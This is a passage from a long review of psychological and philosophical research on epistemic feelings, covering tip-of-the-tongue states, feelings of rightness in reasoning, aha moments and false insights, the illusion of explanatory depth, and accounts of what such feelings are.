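The tip-of-the-tongue state was a fairly good guide to when the gamble was worth taking. In the first experiment, students had to choose an option every time. If they had been taking the same gamble, they would have gained 0.10 points per question when they were in the state and lost 0.16 when they weren't. But students also had other information to go on. When they chose to gamble without being in the state, they were right 53% of the time, enough for a small gain.

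### Persistence in searching

Shen and colleagues looked for signs of continued searching in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of students trying to answer 150 questions, and analysed the results of 26 of them. Alpha waves, which have a frequency of 8 to 12 cycles per second, tend to weaken when people concentrate and strengthen when their minds wander. In the three seconds after each question, these waves were weaker when students were in a tip-of-the-tongue state than when they did not know the answer. The difference emerged after about one second and was gone once the answer appeared on the screen.

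Shen and colleagues suggest that students in a tip-of-the-tongue state kept searching for the answer while the others gave up. But the researchers had not predicted an effect on alpha waves in particular, and the students knew the answer was about to appear, so they may only have been waiting for it. Shen and colleagues reply that waiting should have weakened alpha waves after every question. This reply is not fully convincing, because students in the state may have been more eager to see the answer. A better reply is that the one earlier study of this kind found the same effect without showing people the answers until the end.

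More direct evidence of persistence comes from a related state, a feeling like déjà vu. McNeely-White and Cleary (2023), in *Piquing Curiosity*, found that people who had this feeling when they failed to recall something spent longer trying to remember it than people without the feeling, and came up with more wrong information.

Continuing to search for a word can be counterproductive. Francisco-Andres describes an experiment in which Amy Beth Warriner and Karin Humphreys randomly gave people in tip-of-the-tongue states either 10 or 30 seconds to keep searching before showing them the answer. People who searched for longer were more likely to get stuck on the same words again later. Warriner and Humphreys think that unsuccessful searching strengthens the wrong path through memory. Seeing the answer did not prevent this, but people who found the word unaided were less likely to get stuck on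 it again. A later study found that people also benefited from recalling the word with the help of some of its letters.

Francisco-Andres found that when people resolved an earlier tip-of-the-tongue state on one test, they recalled the word on the next test 79% of the time, compared with 10% when they had not resolved it. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of finding the word, since the words people managed to recall were likely easier for them in the first place.

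### Confidence in a later answer

The state may also affect how well people judge their later answers. *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation* (Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, people saw photographs of 400 famous faces and 200 unknown ones. When they could not recall a name, they said whether they were in a tip-of-the-tongue state and whether their feeling of knowing was high or low. They then saw a name, judged whether it was correct and rated their confidence in that judgment. The second experiment used general-knowledge questions, some of which had no answer. The analyses included 70 people in the first experiment and 47 in the second.

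In the first experiment, confidence averaged 3.08 on a four-point scale after a tip-of-the-tongue state and 1.48 otherwise. Pournaghdali and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how strong the state was and how well confidence separated right judgments from wrong ones. Confidence did not separate them at all when the state was weakest, but it separated them better as the state grew stronger. The second experiment gave the same result.

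One possible explanation is that the state directs attention to memory, which gives people better evidence for judging their answers. Another is that it makes them better at evaluating the evidence they already have. A simpler possible explanation is that people in the state know the answer more often, since confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when people are only guessing. Pournaghdali and colleagues measured sensitivity with a version of meta-d′ that they did not correct for how easy the task was. The state may therefore occur when confidence is already more informative, rather than cause the improvement.

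### How the state differs from a feeling of knowing

In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person feels that she is about to recall a word, whereas researchers usually measure a feeling of knowing by asking people whether they would recognise the answer. Someone may be sure that she could pick out an actor's name from a list without feeling that it is about to come to her. A quiz contestant can also have a feeling of knowing before she has searched her memory, but a tip-of-the-tongue state involves trying to find a word and failing. A tip-of-the-tongue state also tends to grab people's attention, while experimenters usually have to ask about feelings of knowing.

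Schwartz argues that partly different processes produce tip-of-the-tongue states and feelings of knowing. Pournaghdali and colleagues cite evidence that holding other information in mind affects the two differently, and that the brain activity associated with them overlaps only partly. In their own experiments, however, a high feeling of knowing was related to confidence in the same way as a tip-of-the-tongue state.

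Confidence in an answer already given seems easier to separate from the feeling of knowing. Pournaghdali and colleagues cite studies of people with Alzheimer's disease and people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. Both groups had impaired feelings of knowing but were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

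## What makes a first answer feel right?

A feeling of knowing is about an answer a person has yet to find, but people also have feelings about answers they have just given. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people quickly think of 10 cents and settle for it, even though the answer is easy to check. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

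Psychologists often explain such errors with dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive reasoning from slower deliberation. Deliberation takes effort and relies on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind. In the standard version, which Ball and Richardson (2025) describe in *Metareasoning*, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation sometimes overturns it.

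This version doesn't explain what makes people deliberate. They can't recheck everything they think, and someone who has just thought of 10 cents has no obvious reason to doubt it. In *Instinct vs Reason*, the psychologist Valerie Thompson (2010) suggested that people go by a feeling. She divides an intuition into the answer itself and a sense of how right it is. People will probably keep an answer without much thought if it feels right, and are more likely to think again if it doesn't. Her account extends Nelson and Narens's loop of monitoring and control from memory to reasoning.

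### The two-response procedure

To test the idea, experimenters need to know what people thought before they deliberated, so they ask for two answers to each problem. With the bat and the ball, the procedure would go like this:

1. The participant reads the problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind, as fast as she can.
2. She rates how right that answer feels.
3. She sees the problem again, thinks for as long as she likes and gives a final answer.

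The time she takes to give the first answer measures its fluency. The time she spends on the second answer and whether she changes her mind show how much she reconsidered. If Thompson is correct, a quick "10 cents" should feel right, and she should soon repeat it. A slow "10 cents" should feel less right, and she should spend longer on the problem and be more likely to reach 5 cents.

Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook reported four experiments of this kind in 2011, using other problems. Sixty people judged arguments built on "if" statements, 48 judged a three-term version of those arguments, 128 estimated which of two categories a person belonged to, and 64 judged syllogisms, which are arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. In all four experiments, first answers felt more right when people gave them faster. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer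 rethinking it and changed it more often.

Two of these experiments also compared different kinds of problem (Wang and Thompson, 2019, *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*). The problems about categories gave the make-up of a group and a description of one member. In a classic example, the group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and one of them, Dan, enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Dan sounds like an engineer, but the numbers make it more likely that he is a lawyer. When the description and the numbers conflicted like this, people's first answers were slower and felt less right than when the two agreed. People also spent longer rethinking those answers and changed them more often. In the experiment on syllogisms, some problems allowed a shortcut that ignores logic. Answers that fitted the shortcut came faster and felt more right, and people rethought them less.

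A 2013 study used the same procedure with the selection task, a test of logical reasoning devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as that any card with a B has a 7 on its back. They tend to choose the B and the 7, the cards named in the rule. But the 7 can't disprove the rule, whereas a 4 would if it had a B on its back. The 104 participants decided about one card at a time. When their choices matched the cards in the rule, they chose faster, felt surer they were right and reconsidered less. This could explain why the error is so persistent.

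In 2014, another 103 people solved four types of problem, each with and without a conflict. Their first answers felt less right when there was a conflict. This was true even for people who scored low on an intelligence test, though the difference was greater for those who scored high.

### Testing whether ease is the cause

These results are largely correlational. An easy problem might produce a quick answer, a strong feeling and little rethinking without any of these causing another. Even in the comparisons between types of problem, the types differed in what people were thinking about as well as in how fast they answered.

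*Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) reports two experiments with 40 students each. Answers tended to feel less right when students took longer to start responding, but the average correlation was only −.17 in both experiments, so speed accounted for about 3% of the variation in a student's ratings. Students also tended to spend less time rethinking answers that felt more right, and this correlation was much stronger, at −.44 and −.42.

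Stewart and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people judge an answer by the time they spend thinking of it or by the total time, which includes physically giving it. On half of the trials, the researchers slowed the computer mouse, which added about three seconds to the first response. The slower mouse barely changed ratings or rethinking times. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one in the first experiment, and 4.57 and 4.48 in the second.

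People therefore don't seem to infer that an answer is right from the total time they take to give it. But the students knew the mouse was slow and may have allowed for it. The experiments also can't show that thinking of an answer easily makes it feel right, because the researchers didn't manipulate how easily the students thought of answers.

Wang and Thompson tried to change the feeling without changing ease. In each of four experiments, 64 people judged 32 syllogisms. After each answer, they read a question about whether their chance of solving the problem correctly next time was higher or lower than a random percentage, which was either low (10% or 20%) or high (80% or 90%). In the first two experiments, they then rated how right their answer felt from 0 to 100. In all four, they said whether they wanted to try the problem again later.

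The random percentages worked as anchors, numbers that pull a later estimate towards them. Ratings were slightly higher after high anchors than after low ones, but people were no less likely to want another try. The table compares this difference with those between each person's slow and fast answers and between harder and easier problems. The two figures in each cell come from the first and second experiments.

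| Comparison | Difference in rightness ratings | Difference in wanting another try |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high anchor | 2.2 and 2.6 points | None reliable in either |
| Slow or fast answer | 2.4 and 3.3 points | 3 and 8 percentage points |
| Harder or easier problem | 4.4 and 4.2 points | 5 percentage points, then none reliable |

Wang and Thompson conclude that a change in the rating affects behaviour only if ease changes too. The anchors changed ratings only slightly, but that can't fully explain why behaviour stayed the same, because the difference in ratings between slow and fast answers was about as small and behaviour did differ between them. However, as Wang and Thompson acknowledge, the anchors may have changed only the number that people reported and not the feeling itself. If so, the experiment doesn't show whether the feeling matters. Alternatively, ease may drive both the feeling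 and the decision to try again, which would make the feeling a by-product.

The harder problems raise a further difficulty, because they reliably took longer but made people keener to try again in only the first of the four experiments. Wang and Thompson suggest that speed varied too much within each type of problem for an effect to show, and their figures support this. About 56% of answers to easier problems were fast for the person giving them, compared with 45% for harder ones. People were at most eight percentage points more likely to want another try after a slow answer, so an 11-point gap in the share of fast answers should change their choices by less than one point.

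The measure was also weak. People only said whether they wanted another try and never got one, and they may have had little interest in solving more syllogisms. In an earlier experiment on learning word pairs, anchors did affect which pairs people chose to study again.

### Hard-to-read fonts

If people deliberate when something feels difficult, making problems harder to read might improve their answers. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students a test of three problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read the test in a faint, hard-to-read font solved 2.45 problems on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read it in a normal font. Alter and colleagues suggested that the students mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems and so thought harder.

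The finding became well known, but it did not hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among the 7,367 people across the 17 experiments, the average score was 1.43 with a normal font and 1.42 with a hard-to-read one. Only the original experiment had found a significant benefit.

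Even there, the benefit came from a single problem, which asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but 100 is tempting. Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard-to-read font solved it, but only four of the 20 with the normal font did. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the students who read the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance. The hard-to-read font did not help at all on the bat-and-ball problem.

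Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, found that hard-to-read fonts helped only people of high ability. Meyer and colleagues could not confirm this. In four experiments with Yale students, scores averaged 2.16 with the normal font and 2.09 with the hard-to-read one. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit at any level of numeracy.

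Alter and colleagues had also reported that a hard-to-read font helped people judge syllogisms. Their 41 participants got 64% of the moderately difficult ones right with the hard-to-read font and 42% with the easy one. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with 6,935 people and found no benefit. The claim still circulates. Collins (2025), in *The study that just won't die*, quotes a new *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read fonts to make people check AI transcripts more carefully.

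These failures count against the simple theory that any sense of difficulty prompts deliberation. They are less of a problem for the theory that people rethink answers that don't feel right, because hard-to-read fonts do not seem to affect that feeling. In five experiments, Thompson and colleagues found that these fonts changed neither how right people's answers felt nor how accurate they were. People spent longer on the problems, but they may simply have been reading more slowly. How easily an answer came to mind did predict how right it felt, whatever the font.

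### Conflict between intuitions

The psychologist Wim De Neys offers a different account of why people start to deliberate. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, he argues that leading theories fail to explain the switch from quick reasoning to deliberation because they assume that quick reasoning can't produce certain answers. If people could work out that the ball costs 5 cents only by deliberating, they would have no reason to doubt their first answer of 10 cents until they were already deliberating.

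Thompson's theory avoids part of this problem, because an answer can feel wrong to someone who doesn't know the right one. But it is harder to explain why people feel less sure of their first answer when a problem contains a conflict. To be affected by the 995 lawyers, they must have taken in the numbers before deliberating.

De Neys instead proposes that quick reasoning can produce several intuitions at once, some of them logically correct. Ball and Richardson explain how the relative strength of these intuitions might affect the answer. If a person has a strong intuition from Dan's description that he is an engineer, and only a weak one from the numbers that he is a lawyer, she answers "engineer" without much doubt. If the two are about equally strong, she becomes uncertain, which prompts her to deliberate. She may then look for more evidence or a new answer, or just for reasons to favour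 one of the two answers she already has.

Some evidence suggests that people do have correct intuitions. Ball and Richardson report that most people who solved problems like the bat and the ball after reflection had already answered correctly under severe time pressure or while holding other information in mind. *The smart intuitor* reports that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with giving a correct first answer (.44) than with correcting a wrong one (.22). But when people thought aloud while solving similar verbal puzzles, most of their correct answers involved reflection.

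A more direct test is to vary the conflict. In the preprint *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation*, 263 people judged probabilities from descriptions that suggested either one stereotype or two competing ones. The researchers also varied which stereotype the group's make-up supported. With more conflict, people took longer, felt less confident and paid more attention to the group's make-up.

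This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, but people might take the extra time because two intuitions are equally strong, even if they never deliberate. Asking for two answers would help, because it separates the time people need for a first response from the time they choose to spend afterwards.

The two accounts are also hard to tell apart, since an answer with a close rival will probably come to mind more slowly. Their predictions would differ most clearly when a person thinks of only one answer, but slowly. On Thompson's account, that answer would feel less right and the person would reconsider it. On an account based purely on conflict, the person would have no rival answer to make them doubt it.

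### Doubt as an emotion

Both accounts allow that people may experience uncertainty after their first answer and before they decide to think again. In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue that researchers have neglected the emotional side of this experience. They think doubt is unpleasant and that people deliberate to get rid of it.

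They have since tested this with syllogisms, and *Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiments. In one syllogism, the premises were that all primates have legs and that humans have legs, and the conclusion was that humans are primates. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same argument would make birds primates. In the first experiment, hundreds of people had ten seconds to judge each argument. They then rated how blocked or confused they felt and how unpleasant it was to think about the problem, and the researchers combined these ratings into a measure of doubt. People reported more doubt when logic conflicted with what they knew about the world.

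In a second experiment, people had less than three seconds to give a first answer, then rated their doubt and how calm or restless they felt. They could then think about the problem for as long as they wanted. The more doubt they reported, the longer they thought, the more often they changed their answer and the more likely they were to say they had reflected. People with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their first answer, perhaps only looking for reasons to justify it. People with intense doubt were much more likely to change it.

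The findings are consistent with an emotional trigger, but they don't show that the unpleasantness of doubt makes people deliberate. People who say they feel confused may mainly be reporting low confidence, and a neutral sense of uncertainty could also make them deliberate. The researchers also measured doubt rather than inducing it. A better test would make doubt feel less unpleasant without making people more confident. If they then deliberated less, the unpleasantness would probably be part of the cause.

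Doubt alone may not make people correct an error. Sirota, Juanchich and Holford argue in *Rationally Irrational* that people who detect a mistake still weigh the likely reward for correcting it against the effort. A student may suspect that 10 cents is wrong but leave it because there is no reward for getting it right.

### How well the feeling tracks correctness

In experiments on reasoning, the feeling of rightness is usually a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, though it carries some information. Stewart and colleagues found that students' first answers felt slightly more right when they were correct. But the students also rated their answers as feeling more right when the premises were believable, which has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows.

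Ball and Richardson describe experiments in which the psychologist André Mata compared people's confidence in their answers to general-knowledge questions and to problems like the bat and the ball. People were about as confident in their wrong answers to the problems as in their right answers to the questions. They were even more confident when they solved a problem correctly, so their confidence was still a partial guide to whether they were right. Mata's explanation is that people who get such a problem right usually know that the tempting answer is wrong, whereas people who get it wrong don't realise there is another answer to consider.

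The feeling can also respond to conflicts that don't matter. In other experiments that Ball and Richardson describe, people read problems like the one about Dan with an added detail that made the original numbers irrelevant, such as that the psychologists had picked two lawyers and two engineers to interview. People were still slower and less confident when the original numbers conflicted with the description. A loss of confidence may therefore show only that two pieces of information conflict.

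This limits how much the feeling can improve people's reasoning. In the experiments by Stewart and colleagues, students changed about 17% of their answers when they had time to think, but the share of correct answers rose only from about 60% to 62% in the first experiment and from 61% to 63% in the second. The questions were yes-or-no, so every change either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Out of every 100 answers, students changed roughly ten from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

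But psychologists choose these problems because they mislead people, so the results probably understate how useful the feeling is in ordinary life. Koriat found that feelings of knowing were accurate for questions that mostly brought right answers to mind and useless for deceptive ones. The feeling of rightness may follow the same pattern, and most everyday sums are less deceptive than the bat-and-ball problem.

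## What does the sense of understanding respond to?

A student who hears that the ball costs 5 cents may be sure that this is correct without seeing why. When she sees why, she also has a sense of understanding. This sense can be the sudden "aha" of solving a puzzle, the feeling that a conclusion follows from its premises, or the feeling of grasping how something works. People can have each of these feelings without having understood anything, and such cases help show what cues produce them.

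### The "aha" of insight

In a common test of insight, people see three words, such as "crab", "pine" and "sauce", and look for a fourth that forms a compound with each. Some people try candidates one at a time, while for others "apple" suddenly comes to mind with a feeling of pleasure and certainty.

In *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) gave people several kinds of timed puzzle and asked whether they had reached each answer by insight or analysis. Otto's *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* reports that 94% of insight answers to the word puzzles were correct, compared with 78% of analytic ones. When people had to identify an object in a scrambled picture, the figures were 78% and 42%. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, Ellis, Robison and Brewer (2021)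 found a similar gap in more than 400 people solving word triads, with 63% of insight answers and 38% of analytic ones correct.

Guessing probably explains some of the gap. Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight arrives only when unconscious work on the puzzle is complete, whereas someone working step by step can stop early and guess. In the last five seconds before the deadline, 34% of answers to the word puzzles were wrong, compared with 10% of earlier answers, and most of the late errors came from step-by-step work.

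The choice of puzzle may also matter. In *Insight with stumpers*, Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022) warn that laboratory problems make it hard to disentangle the link between insight and accuracy. Someone who thinks of "apple" can see at once that it fits all three words, so the aha may partly be a reaction to checking the answer.

The link is much weaker when people can't check their answers. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, had 100 people solve word triads and think of unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. People rated the strength of any insight after each answer. Within each person, the average correlation between insight and correctness was .59 on the triads. For the unusual uses, the correlation between insight and independent judges' ratings of creativity was only .16. Judges' ratings are noisier than a right-or-wrong score, which would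 explain part of the difference. But with each extra point of insight on a ten-point scale, people rated their own ideas 0.27 points more creative, while the judges rated them only 0.08 points higher.

McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Over the next six months, writers' ratings of their aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while physicists' ratings rose from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that an aha is a better guide in physics, where problems more often have a single answer. However, ratings of ideas without an aha rose in both professions, so only the ratings that had started highest fell. We would expect this if a good mood that evening had raised some of the writers' initial ratings.

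### What an "aha" is a sign of

Psychologists have traditionally treated the aha moment as a sign of restructuring, in which a solver abandons a misleading way of seeing a problem for a better one. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, tested this with 377 students and four puzzles. One puzzle was to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. The students described the first move they thought of, had three minutes to find a solution, and rated from 1 to 5 how much it felt like an aha moment.

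Students' aha ratings were highest when their first move was already right. If the feeling came from restructuring the problem, it should have been strongest in students who started badly and then solved the puzzle. On the coin puzzle, ratings averaged 3.60 for correct solutions and 2.25 for incorrect ones. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an aha from cues such as success, pleasure and ease, much as they infer that they know a name.

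The test is limited because students may have restructured the problem before they reported a first move, and because only 12 solved the coin puzzle after a false start. Wiley and Miller also did not define an aha, so some students may have been rating how pleased they were. Wrong answers can produce the feeling too, though Danek and Wiley found in *What about False Insights?* (2017) that it was weaker than with correct answers.

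### Borrowed conviction

If people treat an aha as evidence, an aha about one thing might make a claim about something else seem true. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 300 people, who read statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with a key word scrambled. Unscrambling "lithium" gives no evidence about how light it is, yet people rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statement was false. The effect was largest when they had felt an aha.

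Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, then tested claims that are hard to prove. Participants might see "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl". They had 15 seconds to find "illusion", rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and then said whether they had felt an aha moment. The researchers ran this experiment on two samples of 1,500 people. In each sample, about a third of the people they analysed saw anagrams, and the rest read the complete claims. In a later experiment, some people solved each anagram on its own and saw the claim ten seconds later.

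| Average truth rating | With an aha | Without an aha |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| Second sample | 7.34 | 6.52 |
| Later experiment, anagram and claim together | 7.54 | 6.60 |
| Later experiment, claim ten seconds after anagram | 6.20 | 6.02 |

The aha moment was linked to higher ratings only when it came at the same time as the claim. In the first two samples, the difference remained when Laukkonen and colleagues compared only solved anagrams, so solving alone does not explain it.

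This is suggestive, but the experimenters controlled only who saw the anagrams and when, not who felt an aha. People may have had ahas on the anagrams they found easier, and that ease, rather than the aha, could have raised their ratings. They also reported ahas after judging the claim, so finding a claim true may have made them more likely to report one. Laukkonen and colleagues reply that people reported ahas about as often with the least believable claims as with the most believable ones.

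People who saw the anagram and claim together also completed the sentence themselves, while those in the delay group did not, so the groups differed in more than timing. Even without an aha, the first group's ratings averaged 6.60, compared with 6.02 in the delay group. Completing a claim oneself may therefore make it more convincing.

Other researchers have induced false insights directly. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) exposed people to words on a theme, then showed them anagrams that looked like a related word but were scrambled versions of a different one. People often gave the related word and had an aha moment about it. In a later experiment with 255 people, reported in *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023), detailed warnings made false insights less common but did not prevent them.

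Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) explain such results by proposing that an aha is a quick substitute for reviewing the evidence. On their account, the feeling reflects how well a new idea fits what a person already believes, so it misleads them when those beliefs are wrong. Koriat's account of the feeling of knowing has a similar consequence, since that feeling is only as reliable as the answers that come to mind.

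### The sense that a conclusion follows

One thought can cause another because of its meaning without seeming to support it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks "I'm having so much fun", finds himself concluding that there is so much suffering in the world. Similarly, a reader can understand every line of a mathematical proof without seeing why one line follows from the one before it.

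One explanation is that the gloomy man lacks a belief that his conclusion follows. Shea, in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, thinks requiring this belief is too demanding, because young children and animals may reason without any concept of one thing following from another. The requirement could also lead to a regress. If a reasoner must believe that her premises support her conclusion, that belief looks like another premise, and she then needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion.

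Boghossian replies that the belief can stay in the background, and the reasoner could state it if challenged. Shea objects that a background belief would not explain why the two kinds of thought feel different at the time. He also rejects the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's view that reasoning is distinctive only because it is flexible. A flexible process might still produce conclusions that did not seem to follow.

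Shea proposes instead that each step in conscious reasoning comes with a "feeling of reliability". The premises prompt the conclusion and the feeling together. If the feeling is strong, the reasoner carries on, usually without noticing it. If it is weak, she is more likely to pause and check.

Suppose that a card with a green top always has a red bottom. When we see a green top, we easily conclude that the bottom is red. Now suppose that a card with a blue top always has a yellow bottom, and we see a bottom that isn't yellow. It follows just as surely that the top isn't blue, but this step feels harder to most people.

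Shea thinks experience gradually adjusts the feeling. A way of reasoning comes to feel less reliable if it leads to contradictions or failed predictions, or if other people object to it. This could be why logic students stop trusting arguments like "If it rained, the grass is wet; the grass is wet; so it rained". The feeling therefore responds to ease and past success, and Shea says it need not depend on understanding why a step is valid.

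The main weakness of the proposal is that the experiments Shea cites measured how people felt about conclusions, not about the steps that led to them. People may find a conclusion hard to believe even when the argument for it is valid. Shea points out that people are more confident in conclusions that follow logically, but this might only be because such conclusions come to mind more easily. A better test would give people different arguments for the same conclusion and ask both how likely the conclusion is and how well it follows. Even then, asking how well it follows might lead people to form a judgment about the steps when they had no feeling about them before.

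Shea argues that the feeling helps to determine whether people draw a conclusion, but he leaves open whether a train of thought must include that feeling to count as an inference.

### The sense of knowing how something works

Trying to explain how a zip works shows most people that they understand it less well than they thought. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices, write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for procedures.

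*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that when people first rate their understanding, they mistake what they could work out by looking at a device for something they already have in mind. Someone who uses a zip every day can picture the slider and the teeth and knows what happens when she pulls, but she may not notice that she doesn't know how the slider makes the teeth lock.

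Wiley and Miller note that people are generally much worse at judging their comprehension than their memory. People can predict whether they will remember a word by trying to recall it. They could similarly test whether they understand how a zip works by trying to explain it, but they rarely do this before deciding that they understand.

Kling, in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, quotes a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which explaining in detail how a political policy would work reduced people's sense that they understood it. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not have this effect. A person can list reasons without finding out whether she knows how its parts connect.

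However, the drop in ratings may not come only from discovering particular gaps. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for instance, people said they knew less about how snow forms. They had found no gap in their knowledge of snow, so they may have concluded that they generally know less than they had thought. Or they may have adopted a stricter idea of what a high rating means, while still feeling that they understood snow as well as before.

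### Clarity as a reason to stop

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that people use the sense of understanding to decide when to stop inquiring. Nobody can investigate everything thoroughly, and people rarely apply a formal stopping rule in daily life, so they use a feeling of clarity as a quick sign that they have done enough.

Nguyen thinks this makes people easy to exploit. When we really understand something, we can classify new cases, see connections and explain it to others with little effort. Someone who wants to spread a false theory can design it to create the same sense of ease, and has an advantage over an honest theorist because the false theory doesn't have to fit the facts. A conspiracy theory that blames everything on one hidden group lets a believer explain any new event within seconds, and she may stop looking before she finds its flaws.

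Nguyen's other example is the standard measures that bureaucracies use. For example, a university that ranks its staff by number of publications gets a clear answer about who is doing well. People may then stop asking whether the number reflects anything they care about.

The experiments on false insight and explanatory depth support Nguyen's assumption that people can feel they understand when they don't. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, suggests that advertisers may already exploit this with posters that contain a small riddle.

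There is less evidence that the feeling makes people stop. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports an experiment in which people compared their answers with the correct ones. Aha ratings averaged 3.29 when people marked a wrong answer as right and 2.44 when they did not make this mistake. A strong aha may have made them less willing to admit an error, or they may have thought their own answer was just as good.

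In the diary study, writers and physicists also felt more inspired on days when they had an aha moment. This is consistent with Nguyen's argument, since a person may work harder on an idea because she has stopped doubting it. To test his argument directly, researchers could present the same false theory in versions that feel more or less clear, then measure how soon people stop looking for evidence against it.

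### One feeling or several

Explanations of all these feelings refer to ease, but the kind of ease differs. When a conclusion seems to follow, the step to it is easy. With an aha, a sudden change from difficulty to ease may matter more. In experiments by Laukkonen and colleagues, people rated claims as truer when they contained an anagram than when they were written out normally, although the anagram made them harder to read. A person who thinks she understands how a zip works has usually not tried to explain it, so her feeling can't be based on how easily she explained it.

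Researchers have therefore not established a single mechanism, and even the aha may not have its own. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) found that people had ahas on ordinary problems as well as on those meant to require insight, but could not establish whether the feeling reflected a special process. None of these experiments measured all three forms in the same people. An experiment that did could test whether making a task suddenly easier strengthens all three, which would be evidence of a common mechanism, or only the aha, in which case "the sense of understanding" probably refers to several different feelings.

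## Are epistemic feelings emotions, perceptions or judgments?

A person can be sure that she knows the capital of Peru before the name "Lima" comes to mind. The philosopher Jérôme Dokic uses this case in *Seeds of self-knowledge* (2012) to challenge a popular theory, which goes back to the philosopher Gareth Evans, of how people know what they believe. According to this theory, people find out what they believe by thinking about the world. Someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war considers the international situation, not her own mind. If she concludes that there will be a war, she can report that she believes it. Philosophers call this the ascent routine.

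Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, explains Dokic's argument using four questions:

1. Is Lima the capital of Peru?
2. Do you believe that Lima is the capital of Peru?
3. What is the capital of Peru?
4. Do you know what the capital of Peru is?

Someone who can answer the first question can use that answer to answer the second. But she may be able to say yes to the fourth without an answer to the third, or even a city in mind. She can't then have used the ascent routine, which starts from an answer.

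Dokic thinks she relies on a feeling of knowing. It is not obvious what kind of mental state this feeling is. She can have it without having the answer, but it seems to be about the answer, or at least about her ability to find it.

### Beliefs and inner scanners

The feeling may simply be a belief about oneself. According to the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2019), when the psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metamemory" for what Hart had studied, it seemed obvious to him that a feeling of knowing was a judgment about what one knows. This view is attractive mainly because it explains what the feeling is about. The belief "I know the capital of Peru" is about a person's own knowledge, and it is false if she doesn't know the capital.

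Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *The nature of epistemic feelings*, objects that the feeling often comes before the belief. Someone about to leave a room may suddenly feel that she has forgotten something. She can't have used the ascent routine to form the belief that she has forgotten something, because she doesn't know what it is. Arango-Muñoz concludes that the feeling gives her a reason to form the belief. She may also check her pockets without forming any belief about her memory.

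This argument is not decisive, because the ascent routine is only one way to form a belief about oneself. She may have unconsciously inferred that she has forgotten something. A better objection is that epistemic feelings can persist after people stop believing them, whereas a belief would normally disappear once a person realised it was mistaken. For instance, people who knew the solutions to some anagrams could allow for this when they predicted how hard others would find the anagrams, but not when they had to answer quickly. The anagrams evidently still felt easy to them.

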